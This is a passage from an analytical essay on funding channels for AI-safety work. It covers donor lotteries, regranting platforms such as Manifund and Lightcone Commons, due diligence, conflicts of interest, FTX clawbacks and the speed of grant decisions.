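| January 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2M | Lorenzo Buonanno won the $500,000 |
| January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2M | No entrant won |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | – |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | An anonymous donor won |

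The pots were often much bigger than the entries. In January 2023, the guarantor's chance of winning ranged from 74% for the $100,000 pot to 96.6% for the $2 million pot, according to an update to *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Kuhn and Baka, 2022). Entrants had therefore put about $26,000 into the smallest pot and $68,000 into the largest. The guarantor won all three pots.

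The guarantor had withdrawn by the next lottery. In the comments on Freeman's *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2023), the organization said the reasons were unrelated to the lottery. The pot fell to $100,000. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) announced the final lottery, in which 21 donors gave $108,578 toward a $200,000 pot.

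In April 2025, Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced that the organization was ending the lottery to concentrate on its pledge. It offered its software to a successor and was in early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nobody appears to have run another lottery since.

Giving What We Can puts donor lottery winnings since 2018 at $4.7 million, across all causes. The pots add up to about $7.4 million, but $2.6 million of that was in 2023 pots that no entrant won. Manifund gave away more than $4.7 million in 2025 alone.

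### What winners did with the money

*Donor lotteries*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reports from three winners. One of them, Telleen-Lawton, gave money to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Another entrant, commenting on Christiano's post, called this an excellent use of a gift that size because it funded a position the group needed to keep working as well as before.

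In *Donor lottery debrief*, Telleen-Lawton (2020) wrote that the grant gave the group time, which made it easier to win substantial funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism and others. The group also expanded several projects, including the Human-aligned AI Summer School and the AI Safety Research Program. This is the clearest case of lottery money helping AI safety, and it came through a general effective altruism group. It also suggests that a winner can fund a good project before larger funders do, although Telleen-Lawton was judging a grant he had chosen himself.

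Gleave (2018) wrote *2017 donor lottery report* mainly for other donors, since several of the organizations he had chosen still had substantial funding gaps. Those gaps don't show whether larger funders had overlooked the organizations or had considered them and said no. Rheingans-Yoo published a two-part report in December 2020, almost two years after his draw.

Gleave's report won a prize from the forum, but one reader worried that it would set a standard for later winners and make them behave more like institutional funders. A winner might have good private reasons for a grant, such as knowing the people involved. The concern is fair, because Manifund values its regrantors for much the same kind of knowledge. But without reports nobody can tell whether winners choose well, and most of the evidence so far comes from people willing to write thousands of words about their choices.

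Buonanno wrote in forum comments that having $500,000 to give made it reasonable to ask knowledgeable people whether a fund or evaluator was reliable. He concluded that one he might otherwise have given to probably wasn't. He also thought that projects needing between $50,000 and $1 million could be too large for very small funders and too small for very large ones. He said that professional grantmakers do cover that range but disagree about where the next $100,000 should go.

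### Does the winner choose better?

In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Kaufman (2022) doubts that a bigger budget changes much. When he worked in a well-paid job in order to donate, he had enough money to justify serious research but didn't do much of it. The research he did left his views unchanged, and he thinks he gave to the same places he would have chosen with far less money.

Christiano replied that in the two cases he knew best, winning seemed to have led to very different grants. He also guessed that Kaufman's budget had been closer to a small lottery than a large one. Kaufman was already an unusually careful donor, so his experience may be weak evidence about someone who had been picking charities casually. Buonanno, for example, said that he learned basic ideas such as population ethics only after he won.

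The strongest criticism of donor lotteries is that professional grantmakers would choose grants better than a lottery winner. *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, an anonymous forum post from February 2025, argued that EA Funds was a better way to get the same economies of scale, because its managers are chosen for their ability and gain experience each year. The writer doubted that a random entrant could beat one of them after 40 hours of research. The writer thought it might take a few months, or about 500 hours, which was too much work for a grant of $100,000 to $200,000.

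If the winner's time is worth $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000, or about 17% of a $150,000 pot. The winner would have to beat a professional by at least that much, which seems unlikely for someone without special knowledge. A winner can give the whole pot to EA Funds, and a LessWrong commenter knew of one who had planned to give to the LTFF. The commenter called that a total waste, but little is lost if the donor would have given there anyway. The greater danger is that a winner overestimates their own judgment, as the anonymous writer feared.

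The case for leaving the decision to a fund has weakened since then. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that the organization's evaluation of the LTFF doesn't show whether donors should rely on the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has a new team. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in catastrophic risk, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready to be assessed. Christiano asked in 2022 which of the many professionals he was supposed to defer to. That question is probably harder in 2026 for a small donor interested in AI safety, and answering it is a good use of a winner's 50 hours.

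### What the losers miss

In the mathematical argument, the hours that losers save count as a benefit, but people also learn by deciding where to give. Kaufman worried most about talking to friends afterward. A friend who asks where he donated wants advice, and "I entered a lottery and lost" doesn't provide any. The friend may conclude that he gambled away his donation. A commenter on Deere's *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017) had already worried that people would think the donor was being swindled.

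Supporters of lotteries suggest giving part of the money directly. Christiano suggested about 10%, while Buonanno recommended an even split. The direct gift gives the donor something to talk about, but it is even smaller than their full donation would have been, so they have less reason to research it. One forum user pointed out that if a large pot makes the winner take the decision more seriously, small direct gifts should make everyone else take theirs less seriously.

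As an alternative, Kaufman suggested that donors research anyway and publish what they find, since others might follow their advice. A commenter who had tried this moved some money, but less than hoped. They ended up with a long list of good projects, not nearly enough money to fund them, and more interest in entering a lottery. Most donors don't publish anything, so the lessons they miss by entering a lottery would mostly have helped only themselves. The loss seems largest for people who work in AI safety or hope to become grantmakers, because they would have reused what they learned.

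### One large grant instead of many small ones

A lottery makes sense only if a dollar does at least as much good in a large grant as in a small one. As an example where it doesn't, Shulman described a group with a $50,000 budget that might well prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. He suggested that small donors use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000, where they could find or create better opportunities, and warned that going into the millions risks missing good small projects.

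A $100,000 pot is tiny compared with what AI safety funders give in a year, so donors have little reason to fear it will use up the field's opportunities. It could use up those a particular winner knows about, but the winner can spread the money over several grants. The exception is a donor who already knows a project that needs $5,000 now. One commenter on Deere's *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* (2020) thought many small donors would do better to explore such projects themselves, because together they would look at more of them than a few winners could.

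Lotteries are also poorly suited to funding individuals. A lottery run through a donor-advised fund can't make grants to individuals, which Shulman noted are the grants where local knowledge matters most. Giving What We Can expected most registered nonprofits to qualify for grants from its lottery and considered special cases individually. A lottery winner would have had difficulty making a grant like Joel Becker's to Rob Long.

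Donors also have to accept that the split of the money may be very different from what the group wanted. If half of the entrants care about technical research and half about policy, separate gifts would support both, but a single winner may support only one. The split would even out over many draws, but there were never more than three pots a year.

Buonanno also raised the unilateralist's curse. When any of several people can go ahead with something harmful, the most optimistic one tends to decide whether it happens. This matters in AI safety, where people disagree about whether some projects do more harm than good. A lottery reduces the number of people who could make such a mistake, but it gives the winner enough money to start a project that a $5,000 gift couldn't have funded. The charity that holds the pot has the final say, but it mainly checks that a grant is legal and fits its purposes.

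### Strangers in the same pot

Entering a donor lottery doesn't change how much money a donor controls on average, whether the other entrants have good or bad judgment. If ten people each put $10,000 into a pot, each has a 90% chance of losing control of their $10,000 and a 10% chance of gaining control of the other $90,000, so each still controls $10,000 on average. Many donors worry that a stranger with bad judgment will win, but for this reason the winner's judgment matters less than it seems to.

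Shulman allowed one exception, which was that entering could increase the harm if other entrants would support something actively harmful and would do so more effectively with a large sum. This risk was probably small because entrants in these lotteries were mostly effective altruists, but it would grow if a lottery became popular with the general public.

One commenter on the 2022 lottery noted that a winner would mostly be directing the guarantor's money, and a guarantor able to stake $2.6 million had probably thought hard about where to give it. Buonanno replied that the guarantor had chosen to take part and would direct as much money on average as without the lottery. His arithmetic is right, but his reply assumes that unpredictability doesn't make the guarantor's grants worse. Shulman's discretionary money had backed earlier lotteries, and another commenter guessed that it came from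 a $5 million Open Philanthropy grant. If so, some winners were choosing how to spend a large funder's money, which affects whether lotteries brought in anything new.

Belfield (2021), in *Alternatives to donor lotteries*, proposed designs including a vote, equal odds for every donor, and separate pots for each cause. Equal odds would give small donors more influence, but a $20,000 donor would have the same chance of winning as a $100 donor, so large donors would have good reason to stay out or split their gifts among friends. Separate pots would keep the odds fair and reassure donors who don't want to fund other causes.

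A donor lottery limited to AI safety might suit employees of AI companies who have money to give but little time to research where to give it. Manifund's self-funded regranting requires at least $50,000 a year, so a lottery could serve those who want to give less. It would still need a guarantor, and Giving What We Can had trouble finding new ones for a lottery open to every cause.

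## Due diligence: who checks a project and who is responsible

The charity that held a donor lottery's pot mainly checked that the winner's grants were legal. Regranting programs and shared rounds put more people between the donor and the project, which makes it harder to tell whose job it is to catch a bad grant. Before the money goes out, somebody has to answer four questions:

- Is the applicant real and honest?
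- Is the purpose charitable in the legal sense?
- Could the project do harm, even if everyone involved means well?
- Did the donor come by the money honestly?

Someone who can answer one of these questions often can't answer the others. For example, a regrantor who works on AI evaluations may quickly see that a benchmark would help a weapon maker, but not know whether a researcher in India can legally receive a grant from a US charity.

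| | Manifund | Lightcone Commons | SFF | LTFF, until August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant | The regrantor, then staff | The evaluator, then the platform's nonprofit or LLC if it makes the payment | At least one evaluator | Fund managers |
| Charitable purpose | Staff | The nonprofit, if it makes the payment | The applicant's own charity or fiscal sponsor | The host charity |
| Possible harm | The regrantor, though staff can veto | Each evaluator and funder, for their own money | Evaluators and funders | Fund managers, by averaging their scores |
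| Legal responsibility | Manifund | Whoever makes the payment | The funders, or charities they pay through | The host charity |

Whoever accepts a donation is responsible for checking where the money comes from, and the newer platforms have published little about how they do this. Manifund's regranting rules set conditions for recipients but don't mention the source of donors' money. Habryka asks each new funder of Lightcone Commons to book a call to agree on how to treat applicants' information and confirm that they will probably give at least $50,000. He sets no other strict requirements for joining. Two of the first round's funders, who together planned to give more than $5 million, are publicly anonymous, though Habryka presumably knows who they are.

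### Is the applicant honest?

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka writes that applicants have good reason to pitch themselves aggressively, and that the vast majority of philanthropists who try to give away large sums fall for grifters or slide into conformity. His own platform still checks projects fairly lightly. If a project never applied, the evaluator fills in basic facts, such as the recipient's type of legal entity, and does some due diligence to avoid fraud. Each application also gets a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. This may help to spot mass-produced applications, but it can't show whether their claims are true. If the platform's own entities send the money, they do a final check, which Habryka expects applicants to fail very rarely.

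Manifund relies more on regrantors knowing the people they fund, or knowing someone who does. This works well against strangers who invent a track record, but poorly against acquaintances who use charm to deceive. One commenter on Habryka's post said they had seen people with disturbed personalities win grants, and recommended that grantmakers read a psychologist's book on how such people manipulate others.

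The most thorough checks in this field have happened outside grant rounds. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal on Manifund, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace spent more than 200 hours investigating the collapse of Leverage Research, a nonprofit research group, and interviewed at least 15 people. They shared the results privately with some people considering involvement with the group but never finished a public version. Lightcone did publish an investigation of the AI safety organization Nonlinear after former staff reported abusive treatment. Nonlinear disputed the account.

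Even at $50 an hour, 200 hours of checking cost $10,000, which is more than the median regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle. No funder will spend that much checking a small grant, so people mostly share warnings by word of mouth. These warnings reach regrantors who know the right people, but not a member of the public who gives through a Manifund page. Private warnings are also unfair to the people accused, who can't respond to accusations they don't know about.

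As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of a grantee defrauding Manifund, SFF, the LTFF or Lightcone Commons, or of any of these funders taking back a grant. This is only mildly reassuring. Manifund's dashboard lists the grants that regrantors made, but not those that staff vetoed or reversed. Lightcone Commons settled its first round only in autumn 2026. A researcher who took $5,000 and did almost nothing would also look much like one whose idea didn't work.

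### Who answers for a recommended grant

On Manifund, a regrantor only recommends grants. Donations belong to Manifund's charity, and the regrantor has no legal right to spend them. The charity must keep control of its funds, as a fiscal sponsor does, and its power to veto grants helps make them legally its own. If a researcher spent a regrant on an election campaign, the tax authorities would hold Manifund responsible, while the regrantor who chose the researcher would lose some reputation and perhaps the budget. A regrantor who lied to the staff or took a share of the money would face much more serious consequences.

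Manifund's regrantors can fund registered charities and individuals, and sometimes for-profit companies after further checks, but generally not political campaigns or lobbying.

SFF avoids part of the problem by requiring independent researchers to find a fiscal sponsor, which must decide whether the work is charitable and take responsibility for it.

On Lightcone Commons, due diligence depends on whether a nonprofit or an LLC makes the payment. The platform's nonprofit pays charities, and its staff decide whether an individual's work is charitable before sponsoring it. A separate LLC signs contracts with recipients that aren't charities, including 501(c)(4) groups, which US law allows to lobby much more than charities. Grants through the LLC don't need a charitable purpose, but some of the funders can only make charitable grants.

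Whether someone can be paid can depend on which entity pays them. Habryka warned that it was nearly impossible to send grants to India, which restricts foreign donations. A commenter in India argued that the law doesn't cover payment for services, so the LLC might be able to hire an Indian researcher whom the nonprofit couldn't fund. Habryka called this a fair point and said he would look into it.

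Funders can also bypass both entities and pay recipients directly. Because funders split the cost of projects, the money for one grant may arrive by several routes. For example, the nonprofit might pay half of a $150,000 grant, and a second funder might pay the rest from a donor-advised fund, whose host does its own checks, or from a private bank account, in which case nobody else has to check anything.

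### The unilateralist's curse

A project can pass all the legal checks and still do harm. Lightcone Infrastructure co-founded MLAB, a bootcamp that taught machine learning to people interested in AI safety. It counts MLAB among its achievements, but also says that the bootcamp led several people to work on making AI more capable. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous could reasonably conclude that MLAB did more harm than good.

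Lorenzo Buonanno raised the unilateralist's curse as a concern about lottery winners. It applies more strongly to regranting, because more people hold budgets at the same time and the most optimistic of them can fund a harmful project alone.

Suppose a project really is harmful, and each of the 22 people who have been Manifund regrantors has an independent 2% chance of wrongly backing it. The chance that a particular regrantor stays out is 0.98, and the chance that all of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 22 times, or about 0.64. So the chance that at least one backs it is

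1 − 0.98²² ≈ 0.36

Each regrantor is right 98% of the time, and the project still gets money more than a third of the time.

Nobody has measured the 2%, so the 36% is only an illustration. It is probably too high for Manifund, partly because only 14 regrantors made grants in the 2025 cycle, which lowers the chance to about 25%. The assumption that they judge independently is also doubtful. Of the 88 projects in the dashboard's list of grants, 25 had at least two regrantors, and those 25 received nearly two-thirds of the money. Five people funded Forethought in the same month. Four people gave exactly $10,000 each to Transluce in March 2026. Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted before funding research on acausal interactions (a kind of coordination between agents that never communicate), and Becker similarly relied on colleagues when assessing Lyptus.

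People who like the same projects will often make the same mistakes. Suppose the regrantors all recognize nine out of ten harmful projects, but the tenth has a flaw they all tend to miss, and each has a 20% chance of backing it. Each regrantor still has a 2% chance on average of backing a given harmful project, but the chance that such a project gets any money is now only about 10%.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one regrantor backs the harmful project |
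|---|---|
| 22 regrantors, independent | 36% |
| 14 regrantors, independent | 25% |
| 22 regrantors, and staff veto half of harmful projects | 18% |
| 22 regrantors with a shared blind spot | 10% |
| 22 regrantors who always agree | 2% |

Shared blind spots have a drawback that the table doesn't show. A harmful project that gets funded has 1.2 backers on average when regrantors err independently, but more than four when they share a blind spot. Harmful projects get funded less often in the second case, but those that do get more money, and the support of four respected people makes them look safer to everyone else.

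Platform review would help if staff looked for this kind of harm, but Manifund's staff mostly defer to regrantors, so their review probably stops fewer than half of harmful projects.

Public comments can lower the figure only if someone who sees the danger writes before the money goes out and the regrantor takes the comment seriously. Comments also help least with the most dangerous projects, because the details of those projects may not be public. Manifund refers grants that aren't suitable for publication to other funders, and even Chen, who would keep almost nothing private, makes an exception for information like how to build a bomb.

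Shared notes let an evaluator's doubts reach everyone else who is considering a project. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can comment on each other's write-ups, but one privacy setting hides a document from direct grantors. These grantors may then miss a warning, though they need it most because they can fund a project on their own.

The strongest protection is to require several people to agree. If a committee of five needed a majority, and each member had the same independent 2% chance of error, it would back the harmful project less than 0.01% of the time. The LTFF's averaged scores worked roughly this way. But a committee would turn down most good projects that only one member understood, and regranting exists to fund those.

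A regrantor can get some of the same protection by asking why nobody else has funded a project. Nanda did this when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He thought other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it for a good reason, so "there's not adverse selection in funding this."

### No vetoes on Lightcone Commons

Evaluators and funders on Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants. Habryka wants people with very different views to split the cost of projects they agree on, without first settling their other disagreements. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports him, because it also applies to vetoes. If 22 participants could each veto a project, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, at least one would block it 36% of the time. People in AI safety disagree so much about what is harmful that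 few unusual projects would be funded under such a system.

An evaluator who is sure a project is dangerous can only argue against it. Even if most funders are convinced and withdraw, one who isn't can still fund it.

Habryka keeps the right to refuse any payment through the platform's nonprofit or LLC, and the law will sometimes require him to. But funders don't have to use either entity, so they can still pay the recipient directly. Refusing a payment protects the two entities from legal trouble but probably does little to protect anyone else.

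### Conflicts of interest

AI safety is a small field, so the people who know a project best often work with it. Manifund lets regrantors fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, subject to a stricter review, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from regrantors, 44% of it from two people who noted conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000, disclosed that she works at the AI Futures Project, which had been working with Lightcone on some new projects. Larsen gave the other $10,000. They were also the two regrantors who wrote that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources. That claim would deserve some suspicion if nobody else had made it, but Eli Rose's account of Coefficient Giving's funding supports it.

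These disclosures are useful, but the dashboard makes them easy to miss. It shortens long comments, cutting off Larsen's note after the first letter, and shows none for most of the smaller projects. One of those is "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning," which received $19,000 from Nanda and, judging by the title, is work by researchers he was mentoring. Manifund's rules allow this, and a mentor is well placed to judge the work, but a donor would have to look beyond the dashboard to learn about the relationship.

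Chen has a different conflict because he helps run the platform and also made 30 of the 146 grants in the cycle. When he gave $10,000 to AI Digest, he wrote that he was excited both to approve the project and to contribute to it. His grants are mostly small, and he is open about them, but when he approves a project he also funds, the staff's review adds little to his own judgment.

In the comments on Manifund's 2023 launch post, an anonymous user objected that the program had given a $50,000 budget to Chen's partner, who had no grantmaking experience. Chen replied that they were married, that she was building the site and needed to use it as a regrantor would, and that Manifund had told its main donor in advance. His partner agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told him she didn't want the role. Other commenters thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough to test the site.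 Chen said $10,000 would cover only one regrant, but the median regrant in the 2025 cycle was smaller than that, which supports the commenters' view.

Lightcone Commons has more serious conflicts of interest because more money is involved. Habryka runs the platform, is one of its evaluators, and heads an organization that depends on donations from some of the same funders. Tallinn, who offered the first round $10 million if others matched it, also lent Lightcone Infrastructure the money to buy and renovate Lighthaven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, could apply. Habryka's launch post has no rule on whether evaluators may recommend their own organizations.

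Funders can normally see the rankings, so an evaluator who put their own employer first would be fairly obvious. But evaluators can use pseudonyms, which makes conflicts of interest much harder to spot. Habryka expects pseudonyms mainly when a funder brings in an evaluator who wants to stay anonymous, and at least that funder would know who the evaluator was.

Fully disclosing connections next to each grant seems a better compromise than requiring everyone with a connection to step aside. That rule would be cleaner, but the field is so small that it would often leave the decision to people who know little about the project. Manifund is fairly close to full disclosure.

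### The FTX bankruptcy

The Future Fund's regrantors had vetted their projects, but this did not protect the recipients from what had happened at the fund's donor, FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

In a US bankruptcy, the estate, which collects the failed company's assets for its creditors, can sue to recover money the company paid out to defraud them. An honest supplier can usually keep its payment because the company got something in return. A charity gives nothing in return, so it may have to repay a gift even if it did nothing wrong and has already spent the money. According to a commenter in a forum discussion with Habryka, a 1998 law that protects some charitable gifts wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't cover gifts from donors who intended to defraud their creditors.

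The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the LTFF and several other effective altruism projects. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, the charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came either from FTX or from a donor who knew it would be used for the settlement and supported that use. In *Habryka's quick takes*, Habryka put the American charity's share at $22.5 million and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering it. BERI, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

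Lightcone's case took longer. It had received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its website LessWrong, a related forum for AI researchers, and a shared office. The estate also wanted the $1 million deposit FTX had paid toward Lightcone's purchase of the hotel that became Lighthaven. The sale had closed a week before the bankruptcy, and Habryka said the deposit was still with the company that handled the sale because nobody was left at FTX to collect it.

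Lightcone asked its two biggest funders for money to return to the estate. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Lightcone then offered a settlement of about $700,000, or 17.5 cents per dollar of the grants, which the estate rejected without a counteroffer. Habryka had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on the advice of several lawyers, and later thought this was something of a mistake.

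The FTX estate filed suit on May 13, 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). It named the Center for Applied Rationality as the first defendant because Lightcone was the center's fiscally sponsored project. The estate had not distinguished between the two in its communications, so the sponsor risked having to repay money that a largely separate team had spent. The case ended in a settlement. Tallinn advanced money for it and is recovering that money through smaller SFF grants to Lightcone.

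Most recipients of FTX grants were never sued. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to file claims, and that American grantees should be safe if they had neither been sued nor signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Recipients elsewhere may have to wait longer. One in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, thought the risk was more hypothetical than real. Another, whose grant was probably too small to be worth recovering, gave all of it to global health and poverty charities.

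Manifold Markets was in a different position because its $1 million from the Future Fund was an investment. Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, received shares in exchange, so the estate at least had an asset it could sell.

Small grantees are somewhat safer from lawsuits when a donor's money reaches them through a charity. In the court papers for the Effective Ventures settlement, the estate said that suing many of the charity's smaller grantees would have cost more than it was worth. Manifund's grantees would probably have similar protection if a donor turned out to be a fraud, but Manifund itself might not be able to repay the money, since its purpose is to pass money on quickly.

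The commenter who explained the 1998 law suggested that legal protection for large corporate gifts might depend on whether the donor had passed an acceptable audit. A platform could apply the same test before accepting millions from a company, much as the MacArthur Foundation asks its applicants for audited accounts. FTX had auditors, so the platform would have to be strict about who did the audit.

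## Speed and running costs

An applicant may have to wait for a round to open, for a decision, and then for the money to arrive. Platforms tend to advertise the shortest of these waits. Manifund says it turns grants around "in days instead of weeks", but it counts its figure of less than a week from when a regrantor recommends the grant. The applicant first has to interest a regrantor, which can take any amount of time.

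### Promised and actual times

Few funders have published how long their applicants actually waited. In the last column, "claim", "plan" and "goal" mark times for which the platform's own statements are the only source.

| Channel | Application to decision | Decision to payment | Wait for a round | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrant | No set time | Under a week | None | Claim |
| BlueDot Impact rapid grant | About 5 working days | – | None | Claim |
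| SFF speculation grant | A week at the fastest, no set time | Within a month for most | None | Claim |
| SFF main round, 2026 | About 5 months from the deadline | By the end of 2026 | Up to a year | Plan |
| Lightspeed venture grant, 2023 | Promised 14 days; at least 23 for many | – | None | Promise and outcome |
| Lightspeed round, 2023 | Promised 30 to 60 days; about 5 weeks from the deadline | By the end of August | Only one round | Promise and approximate outcome |
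| Lightcone Commons round | 2 months from the deadline | Within a month | Up to 3 months | Plan |
| Lightcone Commons direct grant | 1 to 2 weeks | – | None | Goal for later rounds |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | Median 29 days | – | None | The fund's statistics |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Usually 1 to 3 months of investigation | Median 23 days for individuals, 52 for universities | None | Its own statistics for payment |

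Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the only funder here that has published median payment times. Its median of 23 days to pay an individual is several times Manifund's figure, but it is based on actual payments.

The wait for a round can be the longest of the three. SFF ran two main rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one a year since. Its 2026 deadline was April 22, and it expected to announce the grants in September. Someone who applied on April 23 went into the next round. If that round follows the same calendar, they will get an answer in September 2027, 17 months after applying.

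SFF's speculation grants let one person fund a project without waiting for a round. In February 2025 about 40 people had a combined budget of roughly $20 million for these grants, according to SFF. That is about ten times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle. Habryka, who helped design the system, calls it by far the fastest he knows of. But SFF sets no time limit for a decision, and it says that some of these grantmakers may wait until after the round's deadline to see who else has applied. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, which fits that pattern.

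Lightspeed is the only new channel whose promised timelines outsiders can roughly compare with what happened. Applications closed on July 6, 2023. Lightspeed emailed applicants that the venture grants were over around July 29, well past the promised 14 days. Habryka later recalled that everyone had heard about the venture grants within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that email. The full round did better, as he expected to send decisions by August 14 and the money by the end of the month.

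More money then came in, and Lightspeed funded some applicants it had quickly rejected. They were among 27 recipients in a second tranche who had received nothing in the first. The second tranche made up about $4.0 million of the $9.6 million Lightspeed recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list.

On Lightcone Commons, an application sent on August 24, 2026 missed the first round by a day and should get an answer around January 23. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* complained that a wait of two to five months was longer than at other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed pool of applications and that later waits would average about two months. He hopes to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average to two or three weeks. The platform settled its first round by mid-November but limited direct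 grants in that round, so the goal of one to two weeks is still untested.

The LTFF got slower as it changed hands. EA Funds paused its grantmaking while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and warned that it would not process requests sent after May 9 until at least August 1. One applicant had taken "processing" to mean only the final checks and payment. When the fund closed in August 2026, the outgoing team passed its live applications to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Anyone who had applied on June 1 and got nothing from the old team would have waited until about October 23, roughly five times the fund's earlier median wait.

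Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has not promised response times. EA Funds said that responses would be slower in the first few months and that it would give figures in a report due before the end of 2026. This is less attractive than a five-day promise, but applicants can plan for the delay.

A quick decision on a grant doesn't always mean quick payment. In 2024 BlueDot Impact offered grants only to people taking its courses or helping to run them. It tried to answer applicants within two working days but reimbursed them only after they had spent the money, according to its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. This was little help to people who couldn't afford the expense themselves. BlueDot now pays upfront by default.

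### Who gains from a fast answer

Delay is most expensive for people with no other income. A researcher who spends $5,000 a month on living costs and waits five months for a decision spends $25,000, which may be as much as the grant. EA Funds notes that such applicants may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when two Manifund regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The money paid for another six months of research, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

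Bridge funding, which keeps a group going until a larger grant arrives, is of little use if it takes as long as the larger grant. According to Manifund, $100,000 of the $150,000 that Lyptus Research received from Joel Becker was bridge funding, paid in April 2026. Speed matters most obviously for travel, because a ticket to a conference is useless once the conference is over. Manifund also lists computing costs and the chance to hire someone exceptional before they go elsewhere.

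Established organizations gain much less from fast funding. Manifund itself thinks Coefficient Giving and SFF are better at funding an organization's yearly plans because they have far more money, though they move more slowly. An organization with a year of savings can apply in April for money it needs in January, provided the funder keeps to its dates.

Reliable dates matter to small applicants too. In *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a psychotherapist describes applying for a small grant to treat people in the effective altruism movement for free. He told the fund he needed an answer by November 24 and stopped taking new clients in case it said yes. The fund missed the date, and he sent 35 emails to three fund managers without resolving the problem. A prompt refusal would have cost him much less. In the comments, an EA Funds staff member reported a median decision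 time of 20 days across all its funds for applications from the previous 90 days. That median is compatible with a few very long waits. Counting only recent applications can also make a funder look faster than it is, since the slowest cases may still be open.

Most of these channels are quick by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. One person with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that about 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months to respond, and that three to six months is typical. By that estimate, SFF's five months would be normal.

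### Does speed cost quality?

People who decide on grants in a week may make worse choices than people who take months. Nobody seems to have compared how fast and slow grants turned out, but SFF's round in late 2023 offers a partial test. Twelve organizations had already received about $3.7 million in speculation grants when the round's evaluators assessed them, and the evaluators thought seven of the twelve should have received less. After allowing for what Lightspeed recommended for the same groups, the excess was about $1.7 million, or 47% of the speculation grant money.

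More than half of the excess went to two organizations. MATS had received $885,000 in speculation grants, while SFF's evaluators and Lightspeed together recommended about $346,000. MATS has since become one of the best-known programs in the field, so the slower evaluators may have undervalued it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had received $577,000, and the evaluators recommended $60,000 of Tallinn's money. But the Future of Life Institute was giving it $769,000 in the same round, so the evaluators may have thought it had enough. The comparison shows that fast and slow grantmakers often disagreed about amounts, but it doesn't show who was right.

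Slow decisions also aren't necessarily careful. SFF's 2026 evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round that takes six to eight months. Most of that period is waiting, which could be cut without reducing scrutiny. By contrast, someone is studying the project during at least part of Coefficient Giving's one to three months of investigation.

For small grants, a long investigation would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* reports 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, and the application takes about 15 minutes. Manifund's figures suggest that all of these grants date from 2026, which would mean at least five approvals every working day and little scrutiny of most of them. BlueDot looks harder at larger grants, and said in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that it might arrange a call for those above $5,000.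 In a comment on Manifund's launch post, Chen similarly leaned toward moving faster on grants under about $20,000, though he saw value in grantmakers working together.

A fast first grant can also leave the thorough checking to a later funder. Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF's round later that year recommended another $426,000. Manifund believes its regrantors' public comments helped persuade SFF, so SFF's recommendation isn't independent confirmation of the regrantors' judgment. Speed is most dangerous for a large grant to a project that could do harm, because people who might object may hear about it only after the grant has been paid.

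### Why Lightspeed Grants stopped

Lightspeed cost little relative to the roughly $10 million it gave away. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each, or 1% of that total. The bigger expense was about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's. He valued his time to the organization at about $700,000 a year, although he was drawing no salary. If all eight months had been his, the round would have cost about $567,000 in total, so the real figure was presumably lower.

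He estimated that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running Lightspeed rounds. That is 5% of a $10 million round, or 10% of the $5 million that Lightspeed originally planned to give away. The share would be smaller if the staff could run several rounds a year.

Lightcone couldn't find anyone to pay it. Open Philanthropy said it would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped supporting that too. Habryka also mentioned the FTX lawsuit and the attention that a round took from the rest of the organization.

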